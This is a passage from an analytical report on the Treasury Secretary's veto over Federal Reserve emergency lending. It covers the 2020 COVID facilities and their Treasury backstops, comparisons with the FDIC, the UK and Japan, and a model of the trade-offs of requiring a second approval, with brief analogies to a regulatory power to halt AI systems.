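The approval clause applies only to programs under Section 13(3). The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation describes it as a requirement for lending to non-banks, which is usually right but is not the legal test. In March 2020, for example, the Federal Reserve opened a facility that lent to banks so they could buy assets from money market funds, which hold short-term debt for investors who may want their cash back at any time. The Board used Section 13(3) to create the facility, so it needed the Secretary's approval, which he gave, even though the borrowers were banks.

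The Federal Reserve has several ways to supply money without that approval:

| Route | Who receives the money | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Discount window | Banks and similar institutions | Limits on collateral and on the length of the loan |
| Open market operations | Sellers of securities | Only debt that the government issued or guaranteed |
| Central bank swap lines | Foreign central banks | The foreign central bank provides its own currency in exchange |
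| Central bank repo lines | Foreign central banks | The foreign central bank provides US government debt |
| Section 13(13) loans | Individuals and companies, including nonbanks | Only US government or agency debt as collateral; ninety days at most |

The discount window is the Federal Reserve's ordinary lending service for banks. In open market operations, it buys and sells securities, mostly to influence interest rates. Through a swap line, it might give the European Central Bank dollars for euros and agree to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. The European Central Bank can then lend the dollars to banks in Europe. A repo line also supplies dollars abroad, but the foreign central bank gets them by selling US government debt that it promises to buy back. The Congressional Research Service notes that in the 2008 crisis the Federal Reserve lent extensively through the discount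 window and bought government and mortgage-backed securities on a large scale, all under powers other than its emergency lending authority.

Section 13(13) comes closest to the lending that the Secretary controls, because it also allows emergency loans to nonbanks. The Reserve Bank making the loan must consult the Board, but it needs neither five Board votes nor the Secretary's approval. It must find that the borrower cannot get credit elsewhere and that the economy would suffer without the loan, and it must charge more than the highest rate it charges banks. In 2015 a commenter asked the Federal Reserve to limit how often a borrower could renew these ninety-day loans. The Federal Reserve declined and said it would judge at each renewal whether the emergency continued. A nonbank with enough government debt as collateral could therefore borrow for most of a year through four consecutive loans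 without the Treasury's approval.

How useful this freedom is depends on what the borrowers own. If a securities dealer holds $3 billion of government debt and needs cash, the Federal Reserve can buy the debt in the market, lend against it under Section 13(13), or lend to banks that then lend to the dealer. If the Secretary refuses to approve a facility for dealers, the Board loses a convenient tool but can still provide much of the same help in these other ways.

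A finance company that owns only car loans is in a much weaker position. The Federal Reserve cannot buy its loans in the open market or accept them as collateral under Section 13(13), and the company cannot borrow at the discount window because it isn't a bank. The Federal Reserve could lend to banks instead, but banks worried about their own survival may keep the money, as many did in 1932. If the Secretary refuses approval, a company like this will probably get no help from the Federal Reserve.

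Her veto is therefore strongest where the Federal Reserve would take the most credit risk, the risk that a borrower does not repay. This fits, though imperfectly, the argument that choosing among private borrowers resembles public spending. When the Federal Reserve buys mortgage-backed securities with a government guarantee, it takes little credit risk but channels money toward housing. That is arguably the kind of steering that the 2009 agreement left to the Treasury and Congress, but it does not need the Treasury's approval.

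The other routes also affect negotiations over a Section 13(3) facility. The Board can resist the Secretary's demands more easily if open market purchases would calm the same market, and a Secretary who knows this may ask for less. But if the Board chooses a route because it needs fewer signatures, the money may reach the wrong institutions. Lending $50 billion to banks is a poor substitute for a finance-company facility if the banks pass on only $5 billion. An observer would find it hard to tell when the Board is avoiding a signature, because the Federal Reserve often has ordinary reasons for preferring its usual tools.

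### Changed terms, silence and an acting Secretary

The terms of emergency programs usually change after they start. In 2008 the Federal Reserve often announced a size limit or an end date and then revised it as conditions changed, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2020 the Fed lowered the minimum loan in its Main Street program for small and mid-sized businesses from $250,000 to $100,000. Neither the statute nor the rule addresses whether a change to an existing program needs the Secretary's approval.

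The word "establish" again suggests an answer for the easy cases. Lowering a minimum loan adjusts an existing facility, so the Board can probably do it alone. Opening the finance-company facility to shipyards would in effect create a new program, so the Board should need the Secretary's consent even if it kept the old name. Raising the limit from $50 billion to $100 billion is a harder case, because the borrowers and collateral stay the same but the Secretary may have agreed only because the sum was modest. A prudent Board would ask her, especially if it expected to need her approval for an extension a few months later.

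End dates raise a similar problem, because a facility may be due to close before the one-year limit. Three of the facilities that the Federal Reserve opened in March 2020 were originally due to end that September. The rule requires the Secretary's approval to "renew" a facility, and does not limit that requirement to renewals at the one-year mark. The more natural reading is that the Board needs the Secretary's approval to move an end date from September to December, because a Secretary who approved a six-month facility does not seem to have consented to nine months. The Board could still argue that it is free to choose any end date within the first year.

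No provision treats the Secretary's silence as consent after a certain number of hours. In 2002, when emergency lending did not need the Secretary's approval, Congress created an exception for governors who cannot be reached. When it added the approval requirement in 2010, it provided no equivalent for a Secretary who cannot be reached. If a disaster cuts off communications, two governors can therefore act for the seven-member Board, but they still need the Secretary's approval.

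Because Congress dropped the word "written" from the Treasury's draft, the Secretary can probably approve a facility by telephone and do the paperwork later. She could also approve in advance a standby facility that would open when the Board found that a defined emergency had begun. It is less certain that she could approve in advance whatever the Board later thought necessary, because the statute requires approval of a program and she would not know what the program was.

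The approval clause does not mention an acting Secretary either. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally allows an acting officer to perform the duties of a vacant office, so an acting Secretary could most likely approve a facility. An absence of a few hours is harder to resolve, because the office is not vacant and it may be unclear whether the Secretary is legally unable to serve. The Treasury can reduce this uncertainty by settling in advance who may act for her. An acting Secretary also provides a weaker political check, because the Senate may never have confirmed that person to lead the department and the President can choose a replacement at short notice.

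### Other ways to divide the decision

Another emergency decision in American law involves more people. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally use the method that costs its insurance fund the least, which can leave depositors with losses on balances above the insured limit. The systemic risk exception in the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets the FDIC protect those depositors if the cheapest method would seriously damage the economy or the financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend the exception in writing, which means four of five votes at the FDIC and five of seven at the Federal Reserve when every seat is filled. The Treasury Secretary then decides, in consultation with the President.

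Either board or the Secretary can therefore block the exception. Formally, the President has only a right to be consulted, but he can dismiss the Secretary, so his view may carry almost as much weight as a veto. A mistaken rescue is less likely because two boards with separate staffs must agree before the Secretary sees the proposal, but a necessary rescue can also stall at more points. Unlike Section 13(3), the exception can protect the depositors of a single failed bank, which helps explain why Congress wanted more people to agree.

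In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England can lend on its own authority through its published facilities, but it needs the British Treasury's authorization for emergency support outside them, such as a special loan to one troubled firm. Section 13(3) doesn't allow a single-firm rescue even with the Treasury Secretary's approval. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, the British Treasury can also order the Bank to provide support in some crises that threaten public funds or financial stability. The Bank, unlike the Federal Reserve, therefore can't always avoid making a loan it opposes by declining to propose it.

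In Japan, the elected government must act before the central bank can make a special loan, the reverse of the American order. Under Article 38 of the Bank of Japan Act, the Prime Minister and the finance minister may request such a loan when they consider it necessary for financial stability. The Bank of Japan may then lend but does not have to, so both sides must agree, as under Section 13(3). Ordinary loans against collateral need no request.

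Which side asks first affects who has to answer for inaction. A Treasury Secretary can privately discourage the Board from asking for approval, but Japanese ministers make the request themselves. If they want a loan, they must ask the central bank, which must then explain any refusal. If they don't ask, this kind of lending cannot begin, even when the central bank thinks it urgent. The central bank then has to lobby the government for a request, much as a Treasury Secretary who wants a Section 13(3) facility has to lobby the Board.

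None of these arrangements lets officials act first and seek confirmation afterward.

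## Treasury money behind the 2020 lending programs

The law required Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin to approve every emergency facility that the Federal Reserve opened during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and he did. He also voluntarily pledged $215 billion to absorb losses on most of them. The Federal Reserve took on its riskier lending only with this protection, so that lending depended on Treasury money as well as Mnuchin's approval.

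### Permission and money

The Secretary can only approve or refuse a facility, but the size of the Treasury's backstop can also limit how much the Federal Reserve lends. Suppose the Board wants to lend to finance companies, and its staff think a severe recession could wipe out 10 percent of the loans' value. If the Board is unwilling to lose any of its own money, it needs $1 from the Treasury for every $10 it lends. A $5 billion pledge from the Secretary would then support $50 billion of lending, while a $1 billion pledge would support only $10 billion, even though her approval would have the same legal force in both cases.

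If the Secretary approved a facility but offered no money, the Board could still lend without a backstop. Its willingness would depend partly on a legal duty. GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2020) notes that Section 13(3) requires the security for emergency loans to be sufficient to protect taxpayers from losses. The Board can easily meet this duty when a securities dealer borrows $100 against $110 of government debt. The duty is much harder to meet when a city borrows against taxes it has not yet collected, or when a company sells an ordinary bond with no collateral.

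A backstop makes the duty easier to meet by adding collateral. The Federal Reserve lends to a special purpose vehicle, and everything the vehicle owns secures the loan, including the Treasury's money. If the vehicle holds $100 million of company bonds and $10 million from the Treasury, a $100 million loan to it is secured by $110 million in assets. Labonte (2021), in *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*, points out that this is legally a secured loan but economically a purchase, because the Federal Reserve controls the vehicle and "it cannot make a secured loan to itself".

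It is odd that taxpayers' money can satisfy a duty to protect taxpayers. The public bears any loss either way, but there is still reason to prefer that the Treasury take it, because an official with authority over public money has then accepted the risk in advance and the central bank has not had to interpret "sufficient" loosely. But the duty is also no longer much of a limit, since with enough Treasury money the Federal Reserve can satisfy it for almost any class of borrower. The real limit becomes how much the Secretary, or Congress, is willing to lose.

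A power to halt AI systems could come to depend on a second agency's approval in the same way. Suppose a regulator could lawfully order a halt alone but would not do so until the finance ministry agreed to cover the developer's compensation claims. The ministry could then prevent a halt by withholding the money, even though the law gave it no part in the decision.

### The facilities and their limits

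GAO counts thirteen facilities in 2020, including two for corporate bonds and five within the Main Street Lending Program. The table groups these together. The dates come from GAO and the amounts from Labonte.

| Program | Intended users | Announced in 2020 | Size limit | Treasury pledge | Peak lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Large securities dealers | March 17 | None | None | $33.4 billion |
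| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Issuers of short-term debt, mostly companies | March 17 | None | $10 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | Money market funds, through banks | March 18 | None | $10 billion | $53.2 billion |
| Primary and Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facilities | Large companies | March 23 | $750 billion | $75 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF) | Investors in securities backed by pools of loans | March 23 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $4.1 billion |
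| Municipal Liquidity Facility | States and local governments | April 9 | $500 billion | $35 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Main Street Lending Program | Small and mid-sized businesses and nonprofits | April 9 to July 17 | $600 billion | $75 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Paycheck Protection Program Liquidity Facility | Lenders to small businesses | April 9 | None | None | $70.8 billion |

Two programs had no backstop because the Federal Reserve considered them less risky. In one, securities dealers had to pledge collateral worth more than their loans, and they still owed the full amount if the collateral lost value. The other, the Paycheck Protection Program facility, accepted as collateral only loans made under a federal program to help small businesses keep paying their staff. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, guaranteed those loans, so public money already backed them. The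 Secretary's only formal say over either facility was his approval.

Most of the other programs worked through vehicles in which the Treasury held a stake. The money market facility instead lent directly to banks, so it did not need a vehicle, and the Treasury promised to cover losses up to the amount it had pledged.

In the four programs with a size limit, the Treasury pledged 7 percent of the limit for states and local governments, 10 percent for both corporate bonds and TALF, and 12.5 percent for Main Street businesses. GAO reviewed how Federal Reserve staff set the municipal and Main Street percentages. The staff modeled losses if the facilities lent up to their limits and default rates were worse than any in the historical comparisons, then set the Treasury's share high enough to cover them. The municipal percentage was probably lower because a state can raise taxes in a recession, while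 a business such as a restaurant chain may close.

The Federal Reserve and the Treasury agreed on these amounts and the lending terms in regular meetings. Officials from both institutions told GAO that the Federal Reserve had primary responsibility for designing and managing the facilities. That account fits a negotiation between partners better than a Secretary dictating terms, although it comes from officials who took part.

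### Pledged, paid in and left in place

Published totals for the Treasury's support range from about $50 billion to $215 billion. They differ because some include money the Treasury had promised and others include money it had put in, and because the money came from two sources. The larger source was the CARES Act, the relief law Congress passed in March 2020. The smaller was money the Exchange Stabilization Fund already held.

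| | CARES Act money | Fund's existing money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $195 billion | $20 billion | $215 billion |
| Paid in or set aside by late 2020 | $102.5 billion | $11.5 billion | $114 billion |
| Left in place in January 2021 | $40.3 billion | $11.5 billion | $51.8 billion |

The $20 billion covered the commercial paper and money market facilities, at $10 billion each. GAO's figure of $102.5 billion counts only the CARES Act money that the Treasury had paid out by mid-November. Labonte's total of $114 billion includes both sources, and the $11.5 billion difference matches the amount that still supported the two older facilities in January.

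The Treasury paid in much less than it had pledged because it had agreed to invest in two installments for most programs, and lending never grew enough to trigger the second. The New York Fed's *Municipal Liquidity Facility* records a first payment of $17.5 billion, half of the municipal pledge. If the Treasury also paid half of each $75 billion pledge and all of the $10 billion for TALF, the payments add up to exactly $102.5 billion.

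### How the municipal facility worked

States and cities often borrow for a few months while they wait for tax payments to arrive. In March 2020 investors became reluctant to buy this debt, and interest rates on it rose. The Municipal Liquidity Facility bought such notes directly from the governments that issued them. It worked as follows:

1. The New York Fed and the Treasury set up a company called Municipal Liquidity Facility LLC. An agreement of May 26, 2020, the New York Fed's *MLF preferred equity investments agreement* (2020), names the New York Fed as the company's managing member and the Treasury as its preferred equity member, the investor whose money takes the first losses.
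2. The Treasury paid its $17.5 billion into the company.
3. Under the New York Fed's *Credit Agreement* (2020), signed the same day, the New York Fed became the company's lender. All the company's assets secured the loan.
4. When a state or city sold a note to the facility, the company borrowed from the New York Fed to pay for it.
5. As the state or city repaid the note, the company repaid the New York Fed. The Treasury would get its equity back, with earnings, if the notes did not default.

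The New York Fed therefore both managed the borrower and lent to it. The Treasury was the only outside party with money at risk in the company.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of Municipal Liquidity Facility* confirms that the plan was for $35 billion of Treasury equity to support up to $500 billion of notes. The equity was 7 percent of the limit, so a facility that had lent the full amount could have lost 7 percent of it before the New York Fed lost anything. A 9 percent loss, or $45 billion, would have cost the Treasury $35 billion and the New York Fed $10 billion.

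The Treasury's money could provide this protection from an account at the New York Fed, invested in safe assets, while the New York Fed's loan paid for the notes. In the 9 percent case, the company would owe $500 billion and hold notes worth $455 billion, plus the $35 billion in the account. The New York Fed would still be repaid $10 billion less than it was owed.

Under this division, the Treasury would bear any loss up to 7 percent, so it had more reason than the Federal Reserve to insist on strict terms. The Federal Reserve could be more generous because it would bear only the part of a loss above 7 percent, and its staff had sized the equity to make a loss that large very unlikely. Later disputes suggested that the Secretary wanted tighter terms than the Board did, which could have reflected this difference in exposure rather than politics.

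In practice, the Treasury's equity was far more than 7 percent of the facility's debt holdings. The facility bought four notes from two issuers, the State of Illinois and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority, and held $6.4 billion of debt when it closed at the end of 2020. The Treasury had already paid in $17.5 billion of equity. If both issuers had repaid nothing, that equity would have covered the whole loss, with $11.1 billion left over.

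They repaid everything by December 15, 2023. The company had begun returning the Treasury's equity in January 2021 and sent the last installment, including investment earnings, a week after the final repayment. In February 2024 the New York Fed wrote to the Treasury to end their investment memorandum, according to the New York Fed's *Termination of Investment Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

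### The Treasury's say over changes

Section 13(3) and the Board's rule do not settle whether the Secretary must agree when the Board changes the terms of a facility he has already approved. The documents for the municipal facility partly addressed this question.

The facility's term sheet, the published summary of its rules, stated that the Board and the Treasury Secretary "may make adjustments to the terms and conditions" (reprinted in SWFI's *Municipal Liquidity Facility from April 9, 2020*, 2020). This most naturally means that both had to agree to any change, so either could have blocked it. The sentence could also mean that either could act alone, but then the Secretary could have rewritten the terms of a Federal Reserve program without the Board, and Section 13(3) gives him no such power.

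The term sheet was clearer about the end date. It set September 30, 2020, as the last day for buying notes, but the Board and the Treasury could agree on a later date. The Treasury therefore had a say over extending the facility months before the Board's one-year limit would have required an extension. The two institutions extended it to the end of the year.

A more explicit veto covered how the Treasury's own money was invested. Under the New York Fed's *MLF preferred equity account agreement*, the company had to invest the equity according to guidelines that the Treasury and the New York Fed agreed in writing. The New York Fed also had to consent separately as the lender, because the money in the account was part of its security. Either the Treasury or the New York Fed could therefore block the investment of idle equity in assets it thought too risky.

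Returning the Treasury's equity early also required an agreement. The New York Fed's *MLF limited liability company agreement* shows that the New York Fed and the Treasury jointly amended an earlier version to allow additional payments before the company wound up, including the return of the Treasury's capital. So once the Treasury had paid in its money, its control over that money depended partly on the New York Fed.

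The two institutions also acted as though changes to the lending terms needed both of them. GAO credits them jointly with the cuts that lowered the minimum Main Street loan from $1 million to $100,000 between April and October 2020. In June they lengthened Main Street loans from four years to five. They also expanded eligibility for the municipal facility, which was originally open to states, cities with more than a million residents and counties with more than two million. The final thresholds were 250,000 for cities and 500,000 for counties, and a state with too few places of that size could nominate others.

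Joint announcements do not prove that the Board lacked the power to make these changes alone. But the Board had good reason to ask the Treasury before letting in smaller cities or riskier companies, because the Treasury would take the first losses on lending to them. It had less reason to ask when the Treasury provided no backstop, as in the facility for securities dealers.

### How much the facilities lent and lost

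The programs backed by CARES Act money could have supported $1.95 trillion of lending. At the end of 2020 they had $40.7 billion outstanding, about 2 percent of that. The facility for buying new corporate bonds never bought any. Its companion facility bought more than 1,300 existing bonds and shares in bond funds, and TALF financed the purchase of about 250 securities. Main Street made about 1,800 loans, only 15 of them to nonprofits. Its lending grew from $5 billion in mid-November to $16.5 billion when it closed in January.

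The facilities with less Treasury support lent more. The Paycheck Protection Program facility reached $70.8 billion with no Treasury backstop. The money market facility reached $53.2 billion with a $10 billion pledge, while the two corporate bond facilities reached only $14.1 billion with a $75 billion pledge. A large pledge made large-scale lending possible, but it was a poor predictor of borrowing.

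Labonte offers two explanations for the low use, and both may be right. Markets recovered soon after the announcements, so most borrowers could raise money elsewhere, and the facilities' terms were less attractive than those of private lenders. Business groups, banks, and state and local governments told GAO that the terms put some borrowers off. The Federal Reserve had meant to charge more than a borrower would pay in normal times, so that companies would turn to it only when private credit was scarce.

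Low use is weak evidence that the facilities failed. Investors are more willing to buy a company's bonds if the Federal Reserve stands ready to buy them later, so the company may never need the facility. GAO found that companies issued nearly twice as many bonds from March through September 2020 as in the same months of 2019. But during those months the Federal Reserve also cut interest rates and bought huge amounts of government debt, and Congress passed large relief laws. That makes it hard to say how much of the recovery came from the $75 billion pledge, or whether $30 billion would have worked as well.

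Losses were small compared with the pledges. Every program with Treasury backing except Main Street returned a profit to the Exchange Stabilization Fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026). Main Street was the most likely to lose money from the start, because it bought 95 percent of each loan from the bank that made it and the borrowers were businesses that the pandemic had hurt. Borrowers could put off interest for a year and principal for two.

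Main Street's final result is still unknown. The US Treasury's *Exchange Stabilization Fund Balance Sheet* (2026) lists the Treasury's remaining stake in the program at $612 million on July 31, 2026. The Treasury still owed $1.5 billion that it had borrowed within the government to finance the stake. The difference between these figures is not the loss, because the Treasury also held about $1 billion in cash to cover costs and repay such borrowing. The US Treasury's *Exchange Stabilization Fund Notes to the Financial Statements* (2025) show a net cost of $469 million for September 2025, but that figure covers all the CARES Act lending in the fund, including direct loans to airlines. Main Street bought the last of its five-year loans in January 2021, so the remaining debt is probably overdue or renegotiated.

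The Treasury will bear any losses on Main Street loans. In January 2021 it took back the equity that the facilities no longer needed, but it left $16.6 billion in Main Street, as much as the program had lent. Across all the programs with CARES Act money, it left $40.3 billion against about $40.7 billion of lending. The Treasury had originally planned to cover the first 7 to 12.5 percent of a very large portfolio, but the portfolio stayed small and the Treasury ended up covering nearly all of it. The Federal Reserve managed the loans and carried almost none of the risk.

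### Congress's part

Treasury could fund the first backstops without a vote in Congress. The Treasury Secretary, with the President's approval, may use the Exchange Stabilization Fund for almost any purpose, and Congress mostly learns about it from reports afterward. The fund held $94 billion in assets in February 2020. In March, before Congress passed the CARES Act, Mnuchin used it to back the commercial paper and money market facilities. The Secretary and the President, who belonged to the same administration, controlled the money at that stage.

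That fund was too small to support the lending programs that followed. The CARES Act, signed on March 27, appropriated $500 billion to it. Up to $46 billion was for direct Treasury loans to airlines and businesses important to national security. The remaining $454 billion could support Federal Reserve facilities. Mnuchin pledged $195 billion of it and never committed the other $259 billion to any facility.

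By supplying the money, Congress gained influence that it does not have under Section 13(3), where the Board only has to report to it. It attached conditions:

- Businesses could use the facilities only if they were organized in the United States and had significant operations and most of their employees there.
- Main Street borrowers had to accept limits on executive pay, dividends and purchases of their own shares.
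- The Treasury and the Federal Reserve could not forgive the loans.
- Companies under the control of the President, the Vice President, a cabinet secretary, a member of Congress or certain of their relatives could not take part.

The last condition addresses a danger that the Secretary's approval cannot remove, since the Secretary might own a company that wanted to borrow. None of these conditions applied to the fund's older money. For example, the commercial paper facility could buy the debt of an American company with a foreign parent regardless of where most of the company's employees worked. Labonte notes that officials never explained why some facilities used CARES Act money and others did not, even though they announced all the facilities at about the same time.

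The CARES Act did not allow new Treasury investments in the facilities after 2020, and Mnuchin let the facilities supported by the Act expire at the end of that year. That December, Congress rescinded $429 billion of the $500 billion and barred the Federal Reserve from making new loans through those facilities. It also prohibited the Secretary from using the fund's other money to revive the corporate bond, municipal or Main Street programs. This last prohibition did not cover TALF, perhaps because that program dated from the earlier financial crisis.

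The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, expected the rescission to have no effect on spending or the deficit, because the Treasury was not going to use those funds anyway. The new prohibitions mattered more. At the end of 2020 the facilities still held far more Treasury equity than they had lent, so a new Secretary could have approved their reopening without another appropriation. Congress removed that option, using its control of the money to limit which programs a later Board and Secretary could agree to open.

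### What the fund could back today

On July 31, 2026, the Exchange Stabilization Fund held $218.7 billion in assets, but its net position, the amount left after subtracting what it owed, was only $44.1 billion. Most of the difference came from special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund creates for its member governments. The fund held $173 billion of these but had matching obligations of almost the same amount. Nearly all of its net position consisted of $25 billion in US government debt and $19 billion in euros and yen.

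If the Treasury used the $25 billion for a 10 percent backstop, like the one for corporate bonds in 2020, it could support $250 billion of lending. Selling the euros and yen as well would raise the backstop to about $44 billion, which could support about $440 billion of lending. If the lending needed a 12.5 percent backstop, as the Main Street program did, the $44 billion would support about $350 billion.

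But the fund has also agreed to lend up to $9 billion to Mexico and $20 billion to Argentina. Neither country was borrowing in July 2026, but if both drew the full amount, the $29 billion total would exceed the fund's entire holding of US government debt. The fund would have about $15 billion left, mostly in foreign currency, enough for a 10 percent backstop on $150 billion of lending.

The Secretary can also spend the fund on something else in the meantime. CNA's *US Treasury bought yen in July; Fed made no solo FX interventions* reports that on July 31, 2026, the New York Fed sold euros from the fund on the Treasury's behalf to buy $497 million of yen, in an attempt to slow a sharp fall in the Japanese currency. A letter to Secretary Scott Bessent that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on August 13 criticized the administration for giving neither a detailed justification nor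 the amount. The New York Fed disclosed the amount in its quarterly report that November.

The Treasury can raise more dollars, but the available methods are poorly suited to a backstop. It can get dollars from the Federal Reserve by issuing certificates against its special drawing rights. By law, these certificates can remain outstanding only to finance purchases of special drawing rights or exchange stabilization operations, and a facility for car-loan companies would be hard to describe as either. The Treasury can also sell foreign currency to the Federal Reserve and promise to buy it back later, but the Federal Reserve currently limits such deals to $5 billion and would have to consent to a larger one.

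The fund could therefore still back a few facilities for short-term debt like those of March 2020, for which Mnuchin pledged $20 billion. It could not match the $215 billion he eventually pledged, because its net worth is about a fifth of that. The Treasury would need a new appropriation to repeat the 2020 backstops in full. Reviving the corporate bond, municipal or Main Street programs would also require Congress to lift its ban.

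## What a second signature prevents and what it delays

A second signature can stop an official from acting when there is no emergency, but it can also block or delay action in a real one. The balance depends on how often each official is wrong, whether the two tend to make the same mistakes, and how much harm a delay does. In the best-documented cases from 2020 and 2023, the Treasury Secretary approved emergency lending within a day or two, but in all of them the Secretary and the Federal Reserve both wanted to lend.

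### Wrongful and missed actions

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies organizations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. It calls an organization a hierarchy if every level must approve a project before it goes ahead, and a polyarchy if one member's approval is enough. Section 13(3) creates a small hierarchy, because a lending program needs the approval of both the Board and the Secretary.

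Suppose two officials receive 1,000 alarms over many years. Fifty are real dangers that call for action, and 950 are false. Each official acts on 90 percent of the real dangers and 10 percent of the false alarms. The officials judge independently, so a mistake by one does not make the other more likely to make it.

An official who can act alone misses 5 of the 50 real dangers and acts on 95 of the 950 false alarms. If two officials must agree, they act on 81 percent of the real dangers (0.9 × 0.9), missing an average of 9.5, and on 1 percent of the false alarms (0.1 × 0.1), also an average of 9.5. The second signature therefore prevents 85.5 wrongful actions and adds 4.5 missed dangers. That is 19 wrongful actions prevented for each additional danger missed, so the second signature is worth having unless a missed danger does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrongful action.

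The table adds two other rules for comparison. In its last two columns, each wrongful action counts as one unit of harm and each missed action counts as 10 or 30 units.

| Who must agree | Missed actions | Wrongful actions | Total harm if a miss counts as 10 | Total harm if a miss counts as 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official acting alone | 5 | 95 | 145 | 245 |
| Both of two officials | 9.5 | 9.5 | 104.5 | 294.5 |
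| Either of two officials | 0.5 | 180.5 | 185.5 | 195.5 |
| Any two of three officials | 1.4 | 26.6 | 40.6 | 68.6 |

If a missed action does 10 times as much harm as a wrongful one, requiring both signatures is better than letting one official act alone. If it does 30 times as much harm, requiring both is worse, and it would be better to let either of two officials act. A single official's results always fall exactly halfway between the results of requiring both officials and those of allowing either to act, so if reviews cost nothing and take no time, a single official is never better than both alternatives.

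The two-of-three rule leads to fewer missed actions and fewer wrongful ones than a single official does, because one official's hesitation or fear cannot decide the outcome alone. On these assumptions, it does the least harm of the four rules when a missed action is between about 2 and 171 times as harmful as a wrongful one. Section 13(3) has no third office that could sign if the Secretary does not.

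The break-even figure is 19 because there are 19 false alarms for every real one and each official errs equally often on both kinds. If half the alarms were real, the second signature would be worth having only when a wrongful action did more harm than a missed one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) proves more generally that the worse the projects a committee faces, the more approvals it should require.

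The effect of a second signature also depends on how cautious the officials are. If each official acts on a share *p* of real dangers and a share *q* of false alarms, a second signature adds *p*(1 − *p*) missed actions for each real danger and prevents *q*(1 − *q*) wrongful actions for each false alarm. Suppose both officials are cautious and act on only 70 percent of real dangers and 5 percent of false alarms. One official alone would miss 15 real dangers and act wrongly 47.5 times. Together they would miss 25.5 and act wrongly about 2.4 times. The second signature would then prevent about 45 wrongful actions but add 10.5 missed ones, and the break-even figure would fall from 19 to about 4. A second signature is therefore harder to justify when officials already tend to hesitate, for both AI halts and loans.

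### Shared judgment and relaxed checking

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argues that enough reviewers, arranged in the right way, would decide perfectly if their judgments were better than random, and that only cost prevents this. But that result, like the worked case, requires each reviewer to judge independently.

If two officials always reach the same judgment, the pair misses 5 real dangers and acts wrongly 95 times, just as one official would. If the second official copies the first on half the alarms and judges the rest independently, the pair misses 7.25 and acts wrongly about 52 times. The second signature then prevents half as many wrong actions, and adds half as many missed dangers, as it would if the second official judged every alarm independently, so the break-even figure stays at 19.

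The result is worse if the officials share only one kind of mistake. Suppose both rely on the same faulty market data, so they are fooled by the same false alarms, but they hesitate over real dangers for different reasons, such as fear of criticism or a bad experience with an earlier rescue. The second signature then prevents none of the 95 wrongful actions and raises the number of real dangers missed from 5 to 9.5.

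Shared loyalties can have the same effect as shared data. If both officials owe their jobs to a President who wants a program for political reasons, they may both approve it because the President wants it. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) finds that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralized. A poor President could therefore appoint poor signatories to both positions.

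Conversation between the signatories can improve their decisions or make them worse. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each reviewer passes on only a yes or a no. In practice, the Secretary can tell the Board what the Treasury has learned from investors, and the Board can explain which firms are about to run out of cash. Both may then judge better than they would have alone. But if the Secretary's staff simply adopt the Board's analysis, any error in it will affect both signatories' decisions.

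The worked case also assumes that officials check as carefully when they share a decision as when they decide alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this assumption in another setting, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the United States was quickly adding guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gave three reasons why more guards might produce less security:

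- **Common-mode error:** one fault can defeat all the safeguards together, as when several guards depend on the same alarm system.
- **Shirking:** each guard may pay less attention because the others are watching.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

Three problems could weaken the second signature in emergency lending. The Board and the Secretary might rely on the same wrong forecast. The Secretary might skim a proposal because five governors had already voted for it, or the governors might vote for a doubtful program because they expected the Secretary to reject it if it was bad. The Board might also send the Secretary riskier proposals than it would have approved alone.

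A second signature can lose its whole benefit if both officials check less carefully. Suppose each becomes easier to persuade and acts on 95 percent of real dangers and 32 percent of false alarms. Together they miss about 4.9 real dangers and act on about 97 false alarms. One careful official would get almost the same results without the second office or the extra step.

Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 paper gives some reason for optimism. It shows that if all members of a group want the same outcome, and each is more likely than not to judge each kind of project correctly, they should all vote according to their own judgment, however many approvals the group requires. An official would gain nothing by voting yes against their own judgment just because others will also check. But the paper takes each member's accuracy as given, so it does not settle Sagan's concern that officials may shirk the work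 of forming a judgment.

The evidence that redundancy backfires is mixed. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) added guards to a simulated security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error could make extra guards harmful, and shirking made them inefficient and worsened the common-mode problem. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. These results depend on the behavior assumed in the model.

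Bunn's *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* responds to Sagan by citing interviews with guards and other sources, which suggested that the stricter security orders after 2001 had harmful side effects at some US nuclear plants. But he points out that these arguments only show that officials should think carefully about the size of a guard force, and do not prove that more guards would bring no benefit. Similarly, the possibility that a second signatory will check carelessly is a reason to give the Treasury its own staff and make it explain its decisions, but it does not show that the Secretary's approval is worthless.

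### The cost of waiting

Even a correct decision can come too late. In March 2020 the interest rates that financial companies paid on commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, rose by about two percentage points compared with government debt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*. An increase of that size adds about $450,000 to a finance company's cost of renewing $90 million of borrowing for ninety days. A company that finds no lender could fail while it waits for a decision.

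Sah and Stiglitz treat delay as an additional drawback that grows with the number of reviews a project must pass in sequence. A hierarchy is slowest because each level waits for the one below, while a committee is fastest when its members all review the project at once. If the Board and the Secretary each need six hours, they will take twelve hours in sequence but six in parallel.

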